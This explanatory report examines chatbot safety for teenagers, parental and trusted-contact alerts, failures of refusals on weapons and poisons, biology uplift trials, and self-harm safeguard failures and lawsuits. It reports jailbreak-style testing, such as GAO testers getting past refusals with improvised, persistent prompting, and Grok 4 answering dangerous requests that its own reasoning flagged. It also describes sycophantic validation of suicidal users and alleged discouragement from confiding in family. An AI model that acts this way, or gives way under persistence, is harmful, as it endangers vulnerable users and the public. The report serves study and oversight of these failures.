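Teenagers get stricter treatment than adults, so the provider first has to work out which users are teenagers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, on free and paid personal plans. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users enter this mode automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

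The system considers a user's stated age, how they use ChatGPT and their account details. When it is unsure, it chooses the teen version, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*. This default will put some adults in the wrong group. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) explains that they can verify their age to remove the restrictions. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to report the mistake, so it is harder to correct.

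The teen version has stricter safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. OpenAI also tells the model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules matter for suicide prevention because a teenager who treats the chatbot as a close friend may have less reason to confide in a person.

Parents can link their account to their teenager's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. A teenager without a linked parent still gets the stricter model, but OpenAI has nobody to send safety alerts to. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists open questions about the launch, including how many families have linked their accounts and how well OpenAI can identify teenagers who give a false age or don't log in. These factors would affect how many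 teenagers the alerts can protect far more than small improvements to the model would.

### Alerts and human review

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for users in distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By September 2025, the company had introduced alerts for parents. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) describes how software flags a possible risk of self-harm and a review then determines whether to alert the parents. OpenAI has since added alerts about eating disorders and about accounts that it deactivates over threats of violence.

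Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT can choose another adult to be alerted if they may be at risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The chosen contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to contact that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

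Human review reduces false alarms but delays the alert. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour, but an acute suicidal crisis can peak and pass in less time, so an alert cannot replace the helpline that the chatbot offers immediately. The alert may help more over the following days, when a friend who knows about the crisis can stay in contact.

Parents may wait longer for alerts, particularly just after linking accounts. In October 2026, outside testers said they had received no alerts from new linked accounts that discussed suicide. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours. According to the company's statement in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were working. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even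 if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the day they notice something wrong.

The number of reviewers may be a bigger limitation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 1.35 million users a week, the work would take about 112,500 hours, or more than 2,800 full-time reviewers. The alert system has a much smaller load because it covers only people with a linked parent or a trusted contact, and only cases that the software flags as serious. But if many more users signed up, OpenAI would have to hire more reviewers, accept longer delays, or raise the threshold for referring cases to them.

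### Should a chatbot tell anyone?

The clinical case for alerts is that contact with other people protects against suicide. Arthur Evans, a psychologist who heads the American Psychological Association, supported OpenAI's feature for adults for this reason. He argued that choosing a trusted person in advance makes it easier to reach out in a crisis and leaves the user in control. Evans is not an independent source, because his association advised OpenAI on the feature, but the importance of social connection is well established in suicide prevention.

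Some people also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. The chatbot's company may then have the only warning. A therapist who heard the same thing could assess the danger and, in many places, contact someone if it seemed imminent, whereas a chatbot that can only recommend a helpline has to rely on the user to call.

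OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has considered alerting the authorities when a young person is at risk and the parents can't be reached. He called this "very reasonable" in a 2025 interview, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. He also suggested that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. That is about a tenth of the nearly 14,000 suicides a week implied by the WHO's yearly total, and about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT at the time. His figure therefore looks like an extrapolation from ChatGPT's popularity rather than a count of known cases.

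The main objection concerns privacy. People may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out. If they learn that strangers may read the conversation and contact their family, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot will then have no reason to offer them a helpline. Altman has raised a similar concern about lawsuits, in which OpenAI might have to hand over therapy-style chats. He argued that these chats deserve the same privacy as conversations with a therapist (Smith, 2025). But therapists' confidentiality usually has an exception for imminent danger, so this comparison leaves room for alerts, though it supports limiting them to the most serious cases.

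Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' strong objections when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI scans conversations and may report threats against other people to the police. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. A police visit can also frighten or humiliate someone in crisis, and a call from a friend is much less likely to do so.

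Alerts can also go to the wrong person. Adults largely avoid this problem by choosing their own contact. A teenager's alert goes to a parent, who is usually the best person to help but is sometimes a cause of the distress. Leaving out the transcript protects some of the teenager's privacy, though the parent will probably ask what happened. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* presents limited alerts as a way to tell parents about something serious while respecting the teenager's privacy. The company openly puts safety ahead of privacy for minors and lets adults decide more for themselves.

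Which side is right depends largely on whether alerts bring help to more people than they discourage from speaking openly, and the public evidence does not settle this. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls in February 2026, but it gave no numbers, and use of a feature would not show that it prevents deaths. The voluntary design for adults is the easiest to defend on privacy grounds because the user has agreed to it. But it only works if people name a contact before they need one, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone they know may never do that.

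## What happens when safeguards on dangerous synthesis fail?

A chatbot's refusals can fail in several ways. It may answer a plain request that it should have refused. It may refuse one user but give a usable answer to another who asks much the same thing. Or it may refuse at first, then comply when the user keeps trying. The kind of failure affects the trade in jailbroken access as well as safety, because people have little reason to pay for a jailbreak if the chatbot already answers plain requests.

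### Absent refusal: Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025. Over the next two days, an independent safety tester asked it for help with a range of dangerous subjects and then published the results online. Grok 4 gave detailed answers about two nerve agents, a synthetic opioid, plague bacteria and nuclear weapons. It also wrote extremist propaganda and answered a request about suicide. The tester had deliberately avoided sophisticated jailbreaks and thought the word hardly applied, because the model had put up no real resistance.

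Grok 4 showed users a summary of its reasoning before it answered. For some of these requests, the summary described the request as dangerous and illegal, but the model answered anyway. So the model could recognize requests it should refuse, but its training did not reliably make it refuse them. The tester believed that xAI had also intended classifiers to catch such requests, and that the classifiers worked poorly.

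The test is good evidence that refusals were missing, but weak evidence that the answers would help someone make a dangerous substance. The one person who ran it had no interest in the content of the instructions and did not report checking whether they would work. A long answer full of precise figures from a language model can look expert even when the figures are wrong, and one bad step can ruin a synthesis.

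The tester said that by July 15 xAI had added simple keyword filters, which blocked some queries about chemistry, biology and self-harm but none of the approaches in the original report. Because these filters look for particular words, they miss dangerous requests worded differently and also block harmless questions containing those words, such as a history student's. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff on July 16 and knew of no further changes.

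xAI had released Grok 4 without a public safety report. It later said that safeguards, rather than any lack of ability in the model, were what kept Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical misuse, and that the model robustly refused harmful queries. Both this statement and the tester's findings may be accurate, since xAI had time to improve the system in between. But if the safeguards were the main protection, Grok 4 had very little protection in its first days on the market.

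A safeguard can also be missing where the public would never notice. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported on an 11-month gap in the filters that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The chats were with contractors rather than customers, so this was not a failure of the consumer chatbot. But the gap is a reason for some caution about the protections companies describe, because a published description of a classifier does not guarantee that it is running everywhere.

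### Inconsistent refusal: ChatGPT and poisons

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with weapons, but some of the hundreds of users who asked it about poisons and biological weapons received step-by-step guidance that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The Wall Street Journal published its investigation on July 25, 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

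*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". This makes it stronger evidence than the Grok 4 test, whose answers nobody is known to have checked. The exchanges also seem to have come from real users rather than testers.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, so the report may be more about chemistry than its headlines about biological weapons suggest, although many poisons come from plants or microbes. Most poisoners have one victim in mind, so an accurate answer about a poison could contribute to a murder without bringing anyone much closer to a weapon that could injure thousands.

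These numbers do not give a failure rate. Hundreds of people asked and "some" got accurate help, which could mean five people or a hundred. Some of those who succeeded may also have used a jailbreak to get past a refusal.

Trained refusals can nonetheless be expected to be inconsistent, because they are tendencies rather than fixed rules. The wording of a borderline request and the conversation before it can affect whether the model refuses. The provider also chooses roughly where refusals begin. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that fall. Its executives were worried about over-refusal at the time, and a model that refuses fewer health researchers will usually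 also refuse fewer people who want to poison someone.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The suspensions support its claim to identify such attempts, at least for these users, but suspending an account cannot take back an answer the user has already read. If OpenAI followed its own policy, it judged that none of these hundreds of people was a credible danger. That may be right, since many people who ask about poisons are curious or writing fiction, but OpenAI had only the conversations to judge from.

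### Refusal that gives way: the GAO tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested what a persistent user could get from the four most used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports the results. GAO used two of the chatbots, chosen at random, to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. The prompts triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, deleted content and a suspended account. GAO got past the safeguards each time with techniques that it called common and did not publish. Each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

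*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post about the full report, explains that the testers posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from academic studies and two AI security research organizations, but these failed on all four chatbots. The testers succeeded only when they started to improvise. This fits OpenAI's finding that its newest model withstood nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. A model can do very well against prepared prompts and still fail against a person who adapts to its answers.

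GAO then checked whether the plans would work. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad, among others. They also confirmed that some of the suggested materials were available and visited suggested locations, but they built nothing and could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, though the attack's success would also depend on luck and the police.

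GAO ran one test on each chatbot and did not reveal which one produced which plan, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies. Four successes in four attempts is still informative, because a tester who succeeded only half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding all four times.

The companies did not deny that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but they disputed parts of the report. Their main objection, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), was that GAO had no control group of people using only a search engine. Without one, the test cannot show how much the chatbots added. Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, said that GAO had used a paid US account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable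 terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

One company also reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. About a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and many of the rest to redirection toward something less harmful. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, described this as "almost showing off their safeguards". He replied that the testers had still got what they wanted.

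OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three of them, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. An attacker, however, cares whether any answer in a long conversation gets through. If each answer had an independent 0.9% chance of failing, a user would have about an even chance of getting at least one failure within 75 messages. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. The count may also miss plans that violate the policy even though each answer complies with it, and a provider can catch these only by looking at the whole conversation.

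Monitoring across the conversation did not prevent the harm either. One company suspended GAO's account only after the chatbot had provided the plan. Parts of the testers' chat history also disappeared, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error had removed them.

GAO's tests involved explosives and substations, so they are only indirect evidence about nerve agents. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest classifiers on chemical and biological threats, so a request about a nerve agent would probably be harder to get answered than GAO's requests were. Illegal drugs may be closer to GAO's case, because the main safeguard against a request to make a common drug is the model's trained refusal. The tests suggest that a persistent amateur can often overcome such a refusal, but GAO did not ask about drugs, so applying this result to them is an inference.

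### Is the information already public?

Some critics dismiss refusals as "safety theater". They argue that a chatbot learned its chemistry from published text, so anyone who wants the information can find it elsewhere, and that refusing to repeat it protects the company's reputation more than the public. Some people who worry about much more powerful AI add that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, which teaching it to decline harmful requests does not change.

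The evidence of real misuse partly supports the critics. Pearl thinks that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given violent people was general advice and encouragement. He cites a report that members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for an attack, and says a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much. Even GAO accepts that the information in its attack plans "wasn't new".

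GAO answers that chatbots save time, because they assembled scattered information into workable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. Time matters because some people would lose interest or get caught during a long search. But GAO timed only the chatbots and estimated how long the work would take without them, so the companies' complaint about the missing control group applies to that estimate.

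Another reply is that a chatbot can suggest why an attempt failed, whereas a book gives everyone the same instructions. A chatbot can also explain a term the reader doesn't know or fit a procedure to the equipment at hand. Making a chemical involves many small problems of this kind. A chatbot that solves them reliably may be far more useful than the published procedure it learned from, even though every fact it uses is public. It may be less useful than a good manual if its corrections are often wrong.

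Experts disagree about who would benefit most. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He is particularly concerned that chatbots can combine scientific guidance with strategic planning, and he wants companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. Other specialists thought chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by trained scientists. Trained scientists already have the practical skills beginners lack and can tell good answers from bad ones, so a single missing piece of information may be more useful to them.

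The "theater" argument is also hard for a company to use in its own defense. xAI credited safeguards with preventing chemical and biological misuse of Grok 4, which would make no sense if the model's answers added nothing. A company that fails to stop plain requests today may also struggle when its models become more capable and the answers are clearly worth stopping. Refusals can be useful even if they can be bypassed, because some people will give up at the first obstacle.

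Researchers can measure how much a chatbot adds by giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet, then comparing what they manage to do.

### What happened when beginners tried the work

Many studies of uplift have tested what people can find out or plan, because that is cheaper and safer than testing what they can make. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 10 beginners without a science or technical background for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with such a background for longer coding tasks. Such a study can show whether a chatbot helps beginners reach the right answer, but not whether they could then do the work by hand. Studies of real laboratory work have been rare, and most had ten participants or fewer.

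Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants faced five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no procedures, and nobody was allowed to help them. The staff who judged success did not know who had used a chatbot.

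The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes closer than most evidence to measuring how much help a beginner would get from a chatbot with its outer safeguards removed. However, the models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

| What the researchers measured | With chatbots | Internet only | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | No significant difference |
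| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |

In the trial's main result, chatbots made no measurable difference to who finished the core sequence. But only nine people finished it, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The figures are compatible with chatbots either cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

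Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to chatbots makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the estimate suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The estimate still counts against the idea that chatbots of that generation could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist.

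The results for partial progress were more consistent. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group completed the step. Chatbot users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A real attempt would have no eight-week limit, so a person who gets further in that time may be more likely to finish eventually.

The trial also provides evidence on troubleshooting. Chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a routine procedure, but in another task they often analyzed DNA sequences incorrectly and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with chatbots submitted their first orders for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while people without chatbots became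 more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because beginners can copy the hand movements they see on video.

Critics of refusals were partly right about the models of mid-2025. Public sources took most beginners about as far as chatbots did, and the remaining obstacle was often manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. But AI companies have since released much stronger models, including Fable 5, whose laboratory ability led Anthropic to block almost all biology questions at launch. Better models can stop making mistakes such as giving an incorrect DNA sequence, though beginners will still need practice to improve their manual skill. The trial's estimate is therefore more likely to be too low for current models than too high. The trial also included only beginners, so it cannot test the concern that trained scientists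 would gain the most.

### How much of this applies to chemistry and drugs?

Both studies tested biology, and neither included making a chemical weapon or an illegal drug. The three experts who tested Anthropic's latest model on chemistry without safeguards disagreed too widely to support an estimate of uplift.

Some of the laboratory trial's findings probably apply to chemical synthesis, which also requires manual skill, suitable equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had trained chemists and a lot of money, but the sarin it released was still impure. A chatbot could have answered the cult's questions but not supplied the materials or done the work. A group without chemists would face greater practical obstacles, and a chatbot's advice would remove only some of them.

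Chemistry also differs from the biology tasks in ways that could make a chatbot more or less useful, so the size of the biological effect is a poor guide to the size of the chemical one. A simple chemical procedure may be easier to follow from written instructions than work with cells, which can die for reasons a beginner cannot see. But a mistake with a toxic or flammable substance may kill a beginner before they can ask the chatbot for help.

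The "already public" argument is probably strongest for drugs, because illegal producers already make them in large quantities and can teach one another. But a small uplift may matter more when many people try. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people attempt to make a drug and 5% would succeed without a chatbot. If chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely, 70 would succeed instead of 50. The same increase among ten people attempting a chemical weapon would raise the expected number of successes only from 0.5 to 0.7, but could mean far more deaths. The 1.4 comes from beginners building a virus, so the example shows only how the number of attempts affects the result. The real uplift for drugs or chemical weapons could be larger, smaller or close to zero.

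## What happens when safeguards on self-harm fail?

A chatbot that gets a synthesis wrong has probably helped nobody. In a conversation about suicide, it can do harm without stating a single dangerous fact, because the user is the person at risk and the tone of a reply may affect what they do next. (Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the US and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.)

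### How the safeguards fail

The most obvious failure is an answer that contains information about a method of self-harm, though such an answer may look responsible at first. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of conversations between ChatGPT and researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalized plans. A test that checked only for a warning or a helpline number would have passed many of these answers.

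A chatbot may also fail to detect that the user is at risk. It then answers the literal question, perhaps accurately and politely, without asking how the person is.

A chatbot can also endanger users by agreeing with them. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. Someone in despair needs a reason to doubt their worst conclusions, and a chatbot that validates everything they say reinforces those conclusions instead. A filter that looks for suicide methods will miss such a reply if it doesn't mention one.

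All of these failures become more likely as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has acknowledged. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but had trouble keeping appropriate boundaries in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios.

The last safeguard is the alert to a parent or trusted contact. If it fails, the people who could help in person may never learn that anything was wrong.

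### What outside testers found

Two nonprofits have run the main public tests of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Friend* in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a team within Common Sense Media, then published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The Center, which has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a second study, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026.

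| Test | Design | Poor answers | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend*, 2025 | Three simulated 13-year-olds with 20 set prompts each, then the same inquiries repeated on a large scale | 638 of 1,200 judged harmful (53%) | Did not exist yet |
| ChatGPT for Teens assessment, October 2026 | More than 4,000 prompts, before and after the teen version's launch | More than one in four warranted crisis referrals missed | None on more than a dozen new linked accounts |
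| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | 30 questions to each of four linked accounts, then further attempts | 49 of 120 at first (41%), 98 of 120 by the end (82%) | Two of four parents |

None of the percentages in the table is a failure rate for suicide alone. The 53% from the 2025 study covers three simulated teenagers, one who discussed suicide and self-harm, one who discussed eating disorders and one who discussed substance abuse. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that 47% of the harmful answers included a follow-up that could keep the conversation going. OpenAI responded that it was still refining the chatbot.

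The group later sent 120 prompts on the same subjects to both GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was more likely to give a harmful answer and to encourage the user to continue. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI had found the reverse. The results may not conflict, because OpenAI tested a version it had updated specifically for these conversations. But the group and the company each wrote their own prompts and definitions of a bad answer, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the update explains.

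The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the teen version launched on August 18. Some protections held, and some got worse. The teen version missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted. It also scored below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines.

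These were mostly failures to recognize risk and respond to it. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026), the institute found that ChatGPT did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking, but still used other language that invited them to stay, even in a crisis. Counsellors also try to keep people talking, so the invitation isn't wrong in itself, but it becomes a problem when the chatbot offers its own company in place of a human's.

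The institute also registered some accounts as adults and then had testers tell the chatbot they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing. A teenager who gives a false birthday may therefore get neither the stricter model nor the alerts.

OpenAI disputed the assessment, saying the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it rates, and says it keeps full editorial control.

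*Safety Not Found* is the smallest of the three tests but the most revealing about persistence. Brinsa (2026) describes it in detail in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Between October 13 and 16, researchers asked 30 questions from each of four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, one per country. They started a new conversation for each question. The questions were split evenly among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and some of those included crisis resources.

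They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 answers they had judged safe. This produced another 49 harmful answers, about 69% of the 71. The true figure might have been higher, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe.

An ordinary teenager would get harmful answers less often than the 82% found in the test, because the researchers chose difficult questions and kept pushing. The sample of 120 also contains only 30 different questions, each asked four times. But a distressed teenager may well keep asking, and 20 minutes is not long. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers do not apply their method consistently across AI products. That objection matters when comparing ChatGPT with its competitors, but it does not explain the harmful answers.

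One team found no instructions for self-harm, while another, within weeks, judged 41% of first answers harmful. The results probably differ partly because "harmful" covers more than instructions and two thirds of the second team's questions were about subjects other than self-harm. The second team also used only free accounts.

### Why did some parents hear nothing?

In the four-account test, the British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received a second. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the testing ended. No parent received an alert about eating disorders.

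According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the center said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". Two of the four parents in the test did receive an alert, so the center was presumably counting conversations rather than families. The count by family is more useful to a worried parent because it shows whether any alert arrived, but the test included only four families.

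The Youth AI Safety Institute had a worse result. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations about self-harm or a concealed eating disorder that lasted up to an hour without an alert. Only two parent alerts were triggered across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, 2026, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*). Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute therefore suspected that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI instead blamed the delay before alerts start working on a newly linked account.

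The four-account test fits neither explanation well. The researchers left every account alone for at least a day after linking it, which should have been long enough for alerts to start, yet two parents received none. The two accounts that did trigger alerts were new, so they had no weeks of history. OpenAI's reviewers decide which flagged cases to pass on, and they might have made different decisions about similar conversations. The country might also matter, but four accounts are too few to tell. If chance alone had determined which two accounts triggered alerts, there would have been a one in six chance that they were the British and Irish ones.

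### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Tests with simulated teenagers cannot show that a chatbot contributed to a death, because a simulated teenager cannot be harmed. Courts with access to full chat records are now considering whether chatbots contributed to real deaths. Most of what the public knows about those cases is still allegation.

The best-known lawsuit about an alleged safeguard failure is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son that April. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then discussed suicide with it over several months, and that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In an amended complaint, they accuse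 OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its rules on such conversations before he died.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The company's count of referrals does not contradict the parents' main allegations, since the outside tests found harmful information and crisis resources in the same answer. If the count is right, it also shows the limits of referral, because a recommendation that someone has already ignored dozens of times is unlikely to work when the chatbot repeats it. At that point a human probably needs to know. The reference to the terms of use is a legal argument about responsibility, but it is a weak argument about safety because providers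 know that some people in crisis will try to get past a refusal.

Many more families have sued since. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, not all of which concern a death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization that represents plaintiffs, filed three of the newer ones in October. One is from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died by suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that he believes ChatGPT persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. According to the father, words for human flourishing came up 32 times in three sessions. He describes a philosophical discussion that fed his son's despair. If a court accepts his account, the chatbot failed by agreeing with the boy and encouraging him, which a provider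 would find much harder to detect than a request for a method.

As of December 1, 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Causation will be difficult to prove. Suicide almost always has several causes, and people already at risk may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. A record of what the chatbot wrote can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

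State governments have an easier task, because a consumer protection case can depend on whether a company misled its customers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. They filed separately, but the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent investigations. Oregon sued in November, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety.

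### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Its characters are meant to have personalities and form relationships, which OpenAI tells its teen version to avoid.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders on January 8, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users, although the product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". It also alleges that some characters called themselves psychologists or therapists and gave minors mental health advice. The complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the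 allegations.

Several other states had begun investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death suit in which a mother alleged that the company's chatbots had reinforced her son's suicidal thoughts. A federal judge in Florida let most of that case go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The states' investigation has not produced a finding either. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) refers to "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

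The company points to its 2025 decision to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which it called a more conservative step than its peers had taken. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it later announced measures to help users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm find support. The states reply that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

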